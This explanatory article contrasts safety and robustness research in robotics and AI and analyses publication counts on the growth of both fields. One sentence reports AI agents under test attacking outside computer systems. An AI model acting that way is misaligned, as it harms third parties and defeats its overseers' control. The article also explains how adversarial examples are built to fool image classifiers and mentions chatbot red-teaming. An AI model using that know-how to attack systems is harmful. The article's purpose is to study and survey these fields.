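# Safety and robustness research in robotics and AI: how they differ and why both have grown

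## What do researchers mean by safety and by robustness?

Safety research and robustness research both study machines that act with some independence, such as delivery robots and self-driving cars, and the learned software that steers them. Safety researchers try to keep such a machine from hurting anyone or damaging property or the environment. Robustness researchers try to preserve some property of the machine, often its accuracy, when the weather, the users or an attacker change the conditions it operates in. The two groups overlap, and many papers use the words interchangeably, but a machine can have either quality without the other.

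### Safety, harm and hazard

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its definition of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to addressing safety in standards. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, property, or the environment. Safety risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a frequent car crash can be placed on one scale. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level.

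On this definition, whether a machine is safe depends on where it is used and who bears the risk. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted more risk than passengers do today. Safety is also a property of a whole system in its surroundings. Software does harm only through something else, such as by accelerating a vehicle or suggesting a dangerous radiation dose that a physician then gives. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with machine-learned parts, therefore concludes that nobody can establish safety by analysing a learned model alone.

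Researchers disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as harm. The Carnegie Mellon chapter includes stress, financial loss and political polarisation, and gives the example of a video site whose recommendations upset people. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if society considers it severe enough, and a bad film recommendation probably isn't. His talk *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?* also distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is what remains when nobody knows them. For Varshney, making a system safer means reducing both, although he grants that a Bayesian, who assigns a probability to everything, may see no difference between them.

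A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. In the Carnegie Mellon example, a sidewalk delivery robot is going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. Nobody gets hurt if the sidewalk is empty, as it may be most of the time. The hazard can arise from a misjudged speed for the road, a missed pedestrian, a bug in the speed controller or worn brakes. Safety engineers search for such causes in advance to keep the robot out of the hazardous condition.

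This habit of looking for hazards before anything goes wrong came out of the Cold War. Leveson (2003) reports in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that pilots got most of the blame. But ballistic missiles had no pilots, and within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during testing. In one silo, the designers had planned the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile. When a crew had to lower one, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. Fixing each cause after an accident was too costly and, with nuclear weapons, unacceptable, so in 1962 the Air Force published the first military specification for what engineers had begun to call system safety.

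### Reliability, and the tank that shows the difference

Reliability is how consistently a component or system does what its specification requires. Engineers often express it as the average time between failures. Reliability engineering developed from military electronics in the same post-war years as system safety, and Leveson reports that reliability engineers often equate reliability with safety.

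Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which, by her account, no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that, on any fault in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to raise the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents went into the atmosphere. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a parallel. The landing legs and the software both worked to specification, but the legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, and the software took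 it for touchdown, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut the engines down too early.

Raising reliability can make a system more dangerous. The usual example, which the Carnegie Mellon chapter takes from Leveson, is a pressure tank for flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure, causing a more violent explosion. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets dangerous is a safer system, even though the vessel itself is less reliable.

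The example holds when a thicker wall raises the damage per burst by a larger factor than it cuts the frequency of bursts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thin-walled tank bursts once in 1,000 years and does one unit of damage, while a thick-walled tank bursts once in 5,000 years and does ten. The expected damage per year is 0.001 units for the thin tank and 0.002 for the thick one, so the thick tank is five times as reliable but twice as dangerous. If its explosion did only three units of damage, its expected damage would fall to 0.0006 units per year, and it would be the safer tank. Varshney lists a thicker boiler wall than necessary as a standard safety measure, a reserve against overstress. He and Leveson need not contradict each other, because whether extra thickness improves safety depends on the consequences of a burst as well as its likelihood.

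Whether a relief valve makes a tank safe also depends on its surroundings. At the English reactor a relief valve did open, and the accident was the release of material through it. The same valve is more dangerous if it vents flammable gas into a room with a furnace than if it vents the gas into open air.

### Robustness: from faults to formulas

Computer engineers define robustness as part of dependability, the ability of a system to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs when the service visibly departs from what it should be. The attributes of dependability include reliability, which is continuity of correct service, and safety,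 which is "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". Robustness is a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to external faults.

The scheme defines security separately, as a combination of confidentiality, integrity (no unauthorised alterations) and availability to authorised users. In ordinary usage, security means protection against people who intend to make the system fail or to misuse it. *Safety and Robustness*, an entry by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in the handbook of TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI, describes safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment. It adds that the distinction has blurred, because an attacker who fools a robot's camera can cause an accident.

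Machine learning brought a much narrower definition, one that a computer can check. The Carnegie Mellon chapter writes it as

∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, x is an input such as a photograph of a road sign, x′ is any other input, d measures how far apart two inputs are, and ε is a small number that somebody has to choose. The formula means that every input within distance ε of x gets the same output as x. If the model classifies a photograph as a stop sign, it must also classify every near-copy of that photograph as a stop sign.

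No useful classifier satisfies this definition for all inputs at once. If we gradually blend a photograph that the model classifies as "stop" into one that it classifies as "speed limit", the answer flips at some point, and the blends just before and just after the flip differ by less than ε. Researchers therefore ask whether a model is robust at a given input, or average the results over many inputs. The Carnegie Mellon chapter warns that such averages are hard to turn into a claim about reliability, let alone safety. Proving robustness even at one input can take as much computing as several thousand ordinary runs of the model.

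The formula also doesn't require the model's answers to be correct. A model that labels every photograph "speed limit" satisfies it at any ε. Robustness in this sense means that the answer stays the same, which is useful only if the answer was right to begin with.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing d, the measure of how far apart two pictures are. A colour photograph 224 pixels square is a list of about 150,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. If every value changes by 1, no human eye will notice. If d is the largest change to any one value, the new picture is at distance 1. If d is ordinary straight-line distance, it is at about 388, further away than a picture in which a single value has gone from 0 to 255, which is at distance 255. If d counts how many values have changed, the two pictures are as far apart as pictures can be. Tilting the sign slightly, or letting rain blur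 the lens, alters many values by uneven amounts and may count as an enormous change on all three measures, though a driver would hardly call it a change.

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies which changes the model is robust to. The Carnegie Mellon chapter poses this question as "Robust against what?" and calls the choice of distance function the key challenge. For a road-sign reader, it proposes defining a separate distance for each change that engineers can foresee, such as low contrast in poor light, blur from rain on the camera, or rotation from a tilted sign or sensor. The set of changes that a robustness claim covers is called its perturbation set.

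An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The National Academies committee shows a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classifies as an ostrich after an alteration too faint to see. This works because small changes to many pixels add up, as in the sum above, and an attacker can choose the changes so that their total effect pushes the image across the model's boundary between "bus" and "ostrich". In another well-known demonstration, a few stickers on a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

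Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, a robot trained on summer pavements may encounter snow. The formula is little help here because a snowy street isn't a near-copy of any summer photograph. The limits of the training data are also hard to define. The committee notes that in raw pixels every image is far from every other, so "covered by the training data" has no obvious meaning, and that existing methods have difficulty recognising when a new input falls outside the training data.

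### Does robustness include safety?

The definitions so far disagree about whether robustness has anything to do with harm. The same disagreement can also appear within a single document. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues begin their entry by defining robustness as preserving safety first under harsh conditions, and function only if the system is safe. Further down the same page, their keyword list defines robustness as the degree to which a system works reliably and accurately under harsh conditions, without mentioning harm.

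| Definition | What has to survive | Which changes | Does harm enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Dependability, of which safety is one attribute | External faults | Yes, among other things |
| Carnegie Mellon chapter | The model's output | Inputs within distance ε | No |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, opening | Safety, then function | Errors, damage, manipulation, catastrophes | Yes, and first |
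| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, keyword list | Reliable and accurate working | Attacks, implementer error, skewed goals | No |

The Carnegie Mellon chapter takes the firmest position: "Robustness is fundamentally about reliability, not safety." It argues that a more robust model makes fewer mistakes, just as a tank with a thicker wall bursts less often, but each remaining mistake does as much harm as before unless the rest of the system prevents it. The chapter still treats robustness as useful, because a system that detects an unreliable prediction can switch to a simpler, more cautious fallback behaviour.

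The argument is sound if robustness means the constancy of a model's predictions, as it does in the chapter. It doesn't apply to the opening definition in the TAILOR handbook, where robustness means preserving safety itself. The two sides use the same word for different properties. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, says that people can define terms however they like, and that the useful question is which definitions help to solve the problem. Her remark is about safety and security, but it applies here too.

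The following distinction is only a convention, but it can keep the usages apart. A researcher who claims robustness should name a property and a set of changes under which it holds. A researcher who claims safety has already fixed the property, an acceptably low risk of harm, but often leaves the changes unstated. Robust safety then means that the risk of harm stays acceptably low under a stated set of changes. The formula fits this convention, with "same output" as the property and "everything within ε" as the changes. An older rule from Avižienis and colleagues also fits, since it requires a specification to give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for specified classes of faults and a given environment of use.

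Leaving the changes unstated can be dangerous. A company that has tested its robot only on dry mornings can truthfully report no injuries, and a city may assume that the robot is also safe on wet evenings. Standards writers have begun to address this problem. The National Academies committee describes ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that covers the risks that arise when nothing is broken but the system meets a situation beyond its abilities or is misused in a way its makers could have foreseen.

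The convention has limits. A set of changes can include only those that someone has thought of, and the rest belong to the part of the danger that Varshney calls epistemic uncertainty. The formula also requires the property to hold under every change in the set, whereas risk weighs each change by how likely it is, so a robot can have an acceptably low risk and still fail the formula's requirement because of one very unlikely change. And some accidents need no outside change, since parts that work as specified can combine badly under ordinary conditions, as they did in the English reactor.

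### One delivery robot, four combinations

For a robot that carries parcels along city pavements, the property could be that the parcel reaches the door, and the changes could be rain and crowds. The robot is robust if parcels keep arriving under those conditions, and safe if the risk of injury to passers-by stays below the level the city tolerates.

A delivery robot that stops whenever it is in doubt is safe but not robust. It can deliver a parcel on a dry, empty street. In the rain, drops blur its camera and it can't tell a pedestrian from a post, so it stands still until the weather clears. Nobody gets hurt, but the parcel doesn't arrive. Dulac and colleagues describe the same trade-off on aircraft carriers. The navy could reduce accidents by slowing the rate of landings, flying only in perfect weather and using only its most experienced pilots, but it would then fail to train anyone for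 combat.

A robot can be robust but unsafe. One with good tyres, an excellent map and a fixed speed may reach its destination through rain and crowds, but move fast enough to injure the people it runs into. It would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only arrivals.

**Robust and safe.** The robot slows down when the pavement is wet or busy, and arrives late. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if rain halves the tyres' grip, the robot must travel about 29 per cent slower to stop within the same distance. If robustness were judged by whether the parcel arrives within half an hour, the same robot might count as safe but not robust.

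A delivery robot may be neither safe nor robust. When rain on its lens makes it miss pedestrians and misread its position, it keeps its speed, hits people and delivers to the wrong street.

Whether a robot counts as robust depends on which property researchers measure. A delivery robot that stops whenever it is in doubt injures no one in rain or in crowds, so its safety is robust even though its deliveries are not. From the same test in the rain, one researcher could report a failure of robustness and another a success.

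Even the safety of stopping depends on where the robot is, since a halt that is harmless on the pavement creates a new hazard on a tram line. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore include how a system stops operating, and the consequences of its stopping, in their definition of safety. Leveson observes of older machines that operators can rely on shutting down a nuclear plant, but the crew of an aircraft in flight often can't rely on shutting it down.

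## How fast have the two fields grown, and why?

Both fields have grown quickly, though at different times. Papers on robustness began to multiply around 2017, while papers on AI safety stayed rare at the main machine-learning conferences until 2023. Estimates of each field's size depend on how it is defined, because a paper on making a road-sign reader work in fog may count as safety research, robustness research or both.

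### Safety papers at three conferences

A classification from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading yearly machine learning conferences. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability (which includes methods for explaining a model's outputs), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers research on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment, meaning systems that pursue something other than what their makers intended. The language model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it.

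| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

There were 111 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, partly because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall. Safety's share of accepted papers grew 25-fold, which is a better measure of how much attention moved towards safety. The share is also less affected by the missing conference, because it has been similar at all three.

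The figures for the early years are based on very few papers. If the language model had missed nine safety papers from 2019, the true increase would be 55-fold, half of what the table implies. Growth since 2022 is less sensitive to such errors. The number of safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when it more than tripled.

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work. It therefore measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, not the size of the whole field. Safety is also not clearly separated from the neighbouring classes, and a language model given only an abstract will sometimes misclassify a paper.

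Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, the classification contains 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training (training a model to behave as its makers intend), 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Research on adversarial robustness did not shrink after interpretability overtook it. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind before 2023, so at least 184 of the 298 papers on adversarial robustness must date from 2023 or later.

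### What happens to the total when robustness moves

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the three above and others on language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The 2025 share is close to the 6.1 per cent in the table, but both classifications used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, which weakens the confirmation. Silva also classified a sample with Google's Gemma, a model from another family. With the sample weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to count a paper as safety or ethics research for 98 per cent of papers. They agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central to the paper or a side note.

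Silva counted adversarial attacks on language models and AI agents as safety research, and attacks on narrow image-recognition models as reliability research. A paper about stickers that fool a delivery robot's camera therefore isn't safety research, even if the robot could injure someone as a result. Only 127 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers concern adversarial robustness, and more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding how models work. The finding that robustness led AI safety research until 2023 therefore depends on how one classifies work on images. It also rests on just 105 safety papers over three years.

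A broader definition changes the total much more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, include robustness and distribution shift in safety. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the results. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords and 609 that matched both.

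Silva later matched the two collections and looked up how the narrower scheme had classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety. Under that scheme, 27 per cent were classed as safety, 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning, with most of the rest classed as ethics. Counting the reliability papers as safety would raise the number of safety papers in this group from about 510 to about 1,100. Robustness accounts for only part of that increase, because the reliability class also includes work on explaining models and estimating how uncertain their answers are.

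The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". The first half of that definition is close to reliability, and only the second half concerns harm. ETO's list of topics that usually qualify starts with robustness, including adversarial inputs, distribution shift and noisy data, and also covers explanation, bias, monitoring and user training.

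ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 such articles in English between 2018 and 2023, and that yearly output grew by 312 per cent. At that rate, output doubles about every two and a half years. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gives about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022 and growth of 315 per cent, so the pace hardly changed. In the three-conference count, safety papers rose 29-fold from 2020 to 2025, nearly doubling each year.

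| Count | Publications covered | Where robustness goes | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | 55,794 papers, 2019–2026 | Adversarial robustness is a safety topic | 2,328 |
| Silva | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety for language models and agents, reliability for image recognition | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
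| ETO | English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | Safety | About 45,000 |

Safety makes up about 2 per cent of AI research under ETO's broad definition, but 8.3 per cent of papers at the leading conferences in 2026 under a narrower one. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of research. ETO's total for AI includes a great deal of applied work, and few of the researchers who do it submit papers to ICLR. Work on the use of AI in medicine alone makes up roughly a tenth of the total.

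ETO's trend may also overstate the growth in safety research. Its staff labelled a set of articles by hand, wrote simple rules to imitate their judgements, and trained a classifier on the rules' labels. ETO says the rules used keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. If the classifier learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it would find more safety articles in recent years even if what researchers wrote hadn't changed. ETO doesn't report how much the year affected the results, and it asks readers to treat all its figures as estimates.

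None of these counts measures research on harm as safety engineers define it. Silva found that only 11 per cent of safety abstracts contain even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. General references to harmful content or to catastrophe did not count. Silva argues that the prevailing definition of safety excludes harm to Black communities, which no safety abstract in the collection names. The figures also mean that most of what the conferences accept as AI safety describes how a model behaves without saying who is harmed.

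### The United States and China

Authors at American organisations still produce the most AI safety research in ETO's data, but Chinese output is growing much faster. For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one. ETO also covers related topics, which can be compared with AI safety using the same methods.

| Topic in ETO's data | US growth, 2019–2024 | Chinese growth, 2019–2024 |
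|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 66% | 365% |
| Autonomy, including self-driving | 28% | 268% |
| Robotics | 14% | 86% |
| Adversarial machine learning | −9% | 105% |

Safety grew faster than the other three topics in both countries. Output on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them, fell in America and dropped by 13 per cent in Germany, but rose by 395 per cent in India. ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page counts 8,984 Chinese articles on the topic, more than all the Chinese articles ETO counts as AI safety, even though its definition of safety includes adversarial inputs. This may be because the safety classifier tends to exclude articles whose main evidence is better benchmark scores, and many papers on attacks and defences rely on such scores.

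Countries' shares are hard to track over time. American authors appear on 40 per cent (about 12,000) of ETO's safety articles for 2017–2022, 30 per cent (about 13,500) for 2018–2023 and 21 per cent (about 11,800) for 2019–2024. The last period drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year with more articles, so the fall in the count must come at least partly from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the project had improved its records of where authors work. ETO's *Documentation* acknowledges a separate weakness in the Chinese totals, which is that the database leaves out articles without an English title or abstract.

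### Robotics has no good count

Only partial figures of this kind are available for robotics. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) counted the robotics papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, and found 80 in the first quarter of 2015 and more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026. The paper says output doubles about every three years, but its figures imply about every two, since a 39-fold rise in eleven years is a little over five doublings.

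This rise covers all of robotics. If the proportion of papers on safety had stayed the same, their number would also have risen 39-fold, with no change in interest. Part of the rise must also come from more roboticists posting their papers online. Doubling every two years would multiply output more than fivefold between 2019 and 2024, but ETO found that the number of robotics articles less than doubled in China over those years and rose by only 14 per cent in the United States.

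Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown "from tens to over a thousand publications" in a few years. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error, and safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the machine from doing damage, including during training. The figure is an expert impression, given in an introduction without dates, search terms or a list of what was counted. It also covers all safe reinforcement learning, which researchers often test in simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the work involved real robots.

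*A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) searched systematically for work on AI and the safety of self-driving vehicles and found 59 papers. The oldest was from 1987, five were from 2012, none were from 2013, and the number grew continuously from 2014. These papers are enough to show when interest began, but far too few to give a growth rate. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that safety and robustness had the steepest growth curves in AI research between 2020 and 2025, but it treats them as a single group, so it can't be used to compare their growth. Neither source gives a usable growth rate for safety or robustness research in robotics.

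### Adversarial examples and the growth of robustness

Machine-learning researchers have proposed many causes for the growth of both fields. Most of these causes occurred at the right time to explain it, but fewer appear in what the papers cite or study, which is stronger evidence than timing.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the discovery of adversarial examples in image-recognition networks in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which they circulated at the end of 2013 and published in 2014. In one of its examples, a network classified a school bus as an ostrich. Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow, who had both worked on that paper, then wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) with a new collaborator. It proposed an explanation for the effect and a way to produce it with little computation.

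The reason is easiest to see in a model that simply multiplies each brightness value in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. Call the picture x, the weights w and the alteration η. The model's score changes from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε gets the largest increase by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative one, so that

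w·η = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a picture has 150,000 values and every weight has size 0.01, an attacker who changes each value by 1 in the right direction moves the score by 1,500. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 4. This is why a network that copes well with a noisy camera can still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise.

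Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a simple sum, behaves enough like one for the trick to work. Their method calculates whether raising each value in the picture would increase the network's error, then shifts every value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This takes about as much computation as one training step on that picture. Anyone with a trained network could now produce adversarial examples in bulk, measure how often the network failed and propose a defence.

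Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, traced what followed using a map of scientific literature that groups papers by their citations of one another. They found three groups with a large amount of robustness research, totaling 6,154 papers. The groups contain almost no papers from before 2014, and they grow slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, deals almost exclusively with adversarial examples. The two founding papers are the most cited works in the three groups.

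The dates, subject and citations all fit, making this the best-supported explanation for the growth of robustness research up to 2020. The search method somewhat exaggerates the result, however. Toner and Acharya used adversarial inputs as a search term but left out "distributional shift" because researchers in many other areas use the phrase too. Their search was therefore more likely to miss work on rain, snow and unfamiliar streets than work on attackers. The citations also don't explain why the growth didn't start until 2017. By then many more people were using deep learning, so there were more networks to attack and more people able to attack them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found increasing growth in safety papers from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning, an assumption it doesn't test.

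### Language models and the growth of AI safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Conference papers usually take several months to go from idea to acceptance, so 2024 was the first year authors at all three conferences had plenty of time to respond. That year, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent.

The content of the papers also changed. Silva found that research on understanding models fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025. Research on attacking, defending and constraining models and testing them for threats rose from 18 to 60 per cent, as red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew along with chat models. ETO reports more than 130,000 English-language articles on language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886 per cent.

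Part of this growth may come from how papers are classified. Suppose a researcher spent 2020 looking for small alterations that fool an image classifier, and 2024 looking for phrases that get a chatbot to give forbidden answers. The work is similar, but Silva's rules count the earlier papers as reliability research and the later ones as safety research. A shift of interest from images to language would therefore increase the number of papers counted as safety research even if nobody had become more concerned about harm.

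ETO's figures suggest that relabelling doesn't fully explain the growth. ETO counts attacks on both kinds of model as safety research, so a shift from one to the other shouldn't affect its total, but it reports an especially big jump in 2023. It also includes work outside the conferences, which could explain why the jump appears a year earlier in its data. The arrival of widely used language models is therefore the best-supported explanation for the recent growth of AI safety research.

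### Explanations that rest mainly on timing

**Learned components in cars and robots.** Brunke and colleagues attribute the growth of safety research in robotics to the spread of machine learning. Successes in computer vision and language processing encouraged roboticists to let their machines learn from data, and physics simulators made such methods easier to try. But a robot that learns by trial and error can break itself or hurt someone while learning. This account comes from researchers in the field and fits the growth in work on AI and self-driving safety from 2014, but nobody has measured the effect.

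Accidents explain the growth less well. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash in Florida in May 2016, and a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, but papers on AI and self-driving safety were already increasing before either death. A Cruise robotaxi accident in San Francisco in October 2023 came shortly before the jump in safety papers at the conferences, but that jump came largely from work on language models. The accidents may well have influenced regulators and companies more than they influenced the academic authors whose papers were counted.

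Public funding from two programmes at DARPA, the American defence research agency, may have sustained the growth in robustness papers but cannot have started it. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme, for assurance of systems that learn, in 2017, when robustness papers were already taking off. It announced GARD, its programme on defending machine learning against deception, in 2019. The National Science Foundation opened its programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, just before the jump of 2024, but new grants seldom produce many accepted papers within a year.

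The publication counts above don't show how many papers DARPA or the NSF funded. The three-conference count does include a search for links to organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to alter the result. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, is acknowledged in 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers with searchable full text. Most of the growth therefore came from people with no recorded link to the specialised safety organisations, though these may still have influenced which problems those people chose.

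**Legal duties.** Toner and Acharya found that the European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability research, but not in robustness research. They suggest that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law enacted in 2016, may have encouraged the interpretability work because it has provisions on explaining how a system has processed someone's data. Lawyers disagree about whether those provisions give a right to an explanation of a machine-learning model, but the possibility alone might have been enough to encourage the research.

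The effect of European law is harder to see in the totals for AI safety. If the law were a strong cause, output should have risen faster in EU countries than in comparable countries outside the Union. In ETO's figures for 2019–2024, output rose by 139 per cent in Germany, 109 per cent in France and 176 per cent in Italy, compared with 130 per cent in Japan, 137 per cent in Canada and 177 per cent in Australia. The test is rough because companies outside Europe must also obey EU law when they sell in the EU, and the EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024.

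Incidents in which AI agents under test attacked outside computer systems can't explain any of the growth in the table, because they became public in the summer of 2026, after the year's ICLR and ICML papers were written. Mass production of humanoid robots is also too recent. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, and that an industry ministry official expects more than 100,000 for the full year. The ministry has also proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would cover privacy, accountability and emotional dependence on robots. Production on this scale and rules of this kind could lead to more research, but the effect would appear in papers from 2027 onwards.

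### Does robustness grow because it is easy to measure?

Robustness may also attract papers because it is easy to state and benchmark. A researcher can take a public set of pictures, fix the largest allowed change ε, attack a network and report the percentage it still classifies correctly, which the next researcher can try to beat. There is no such score for a hazard on a pavement, because someone has to define the harm and estimate how often it would occur on real streets.

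The distribution of topics fits the suggestion. Robustness to adversarial examples is simple to score, and adversarial examples account for most of the robustness papers that Toner and Acharya found. Among 2,182 papers, Silva found only 28 on deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks and ways of controlling an untrustworthy model. Benchmarks for those topics are harder to build, but the people who study them may also prefer to publish outside the conferences.

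Ease of measurement is less convincing as a difference between robustness and AI safety, because safety papers at these conferences also favour automated scores. In the same collection, 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, about 1 per cent studied people and fewer than 1 per cent drew on deployed systems. Ease of measurement also can't explain the changes since 2019, because adversarial examples remained as easy to measure while the number of American papers on adversarial machine learning fell and the number of Chinese ones doubled. It plausibly explains why a topic grows quickly once someone has discovered it, but not when that happens or which countries take part. No study has tested this explanation directly.

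### Did the two fields grow for different reasons?

In machine learning, a technical discovery about image classifiers set off the growth of robustness research, and a new kind of product used by millions of people set off the later growth of AI safety. In the American figures for 2019–2024, safety rose by 66 per cent while adversarial machine learning fell by 9 per cent, which is hard to explain by a single cause that raised both.

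The causes were not fully independent, though. Many of the newer safety papers describe attacks on language models and defences against them, so the work that followed ChatGPT took part of its method from research on adversarial examples. Some of the American decline may be due to researchers switching from images to chatbots, but checking this would require tracking individual authors between topics, which none of the counts does.

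In robotics, both fields seem to have grown for the same reason. A controller derived from a known model of a machine can come with a guarantee for known operating conditions. A learned controller is more adaptable but usually lacks that guarantee. Brunke and colleagues describe safety research as trying to recover some of the guarantee by limiting what the robot may do, and robustness research as trying to do so by preparing the robot for the worst case. On their account, roboticists needed more of both as soon as they began using learned controllers.

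## How does control theory separate safety from robustness?

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes, provides the guarantees that roboticists lose when they switch to learned controllers. It defines safety and robustness separately. A machine is safe if it stays within a chosen set of harmless states whenever it starts there. Robustness describes how well a guarantee holds despite disturbances and errors in the model of the machine. That guarantee may be about safety or about stability, which means that the machine settles at the state its designers want.

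In *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, El Mabsout (2022) uses an oven to distinguish safety from stability. The oven is safe if it stays below 400 °F, and stable if it settles at the desired 200 °F. An oven that reaches 450 °F before settling at 200 °F is stable but unsafe. Either property may no longer hold if the kitchen is colder or the heater is stronger than the model assumes.

Control theorists worked out the robustness of stability before that of safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) report in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* that engineers who wanted robust safety usually added a buffer, with no method for calculating how big it had to be. For example, small sensing errors in a lane-keeping system could carry a car over the line when the lane was narrow.

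### Staying inside the safe set

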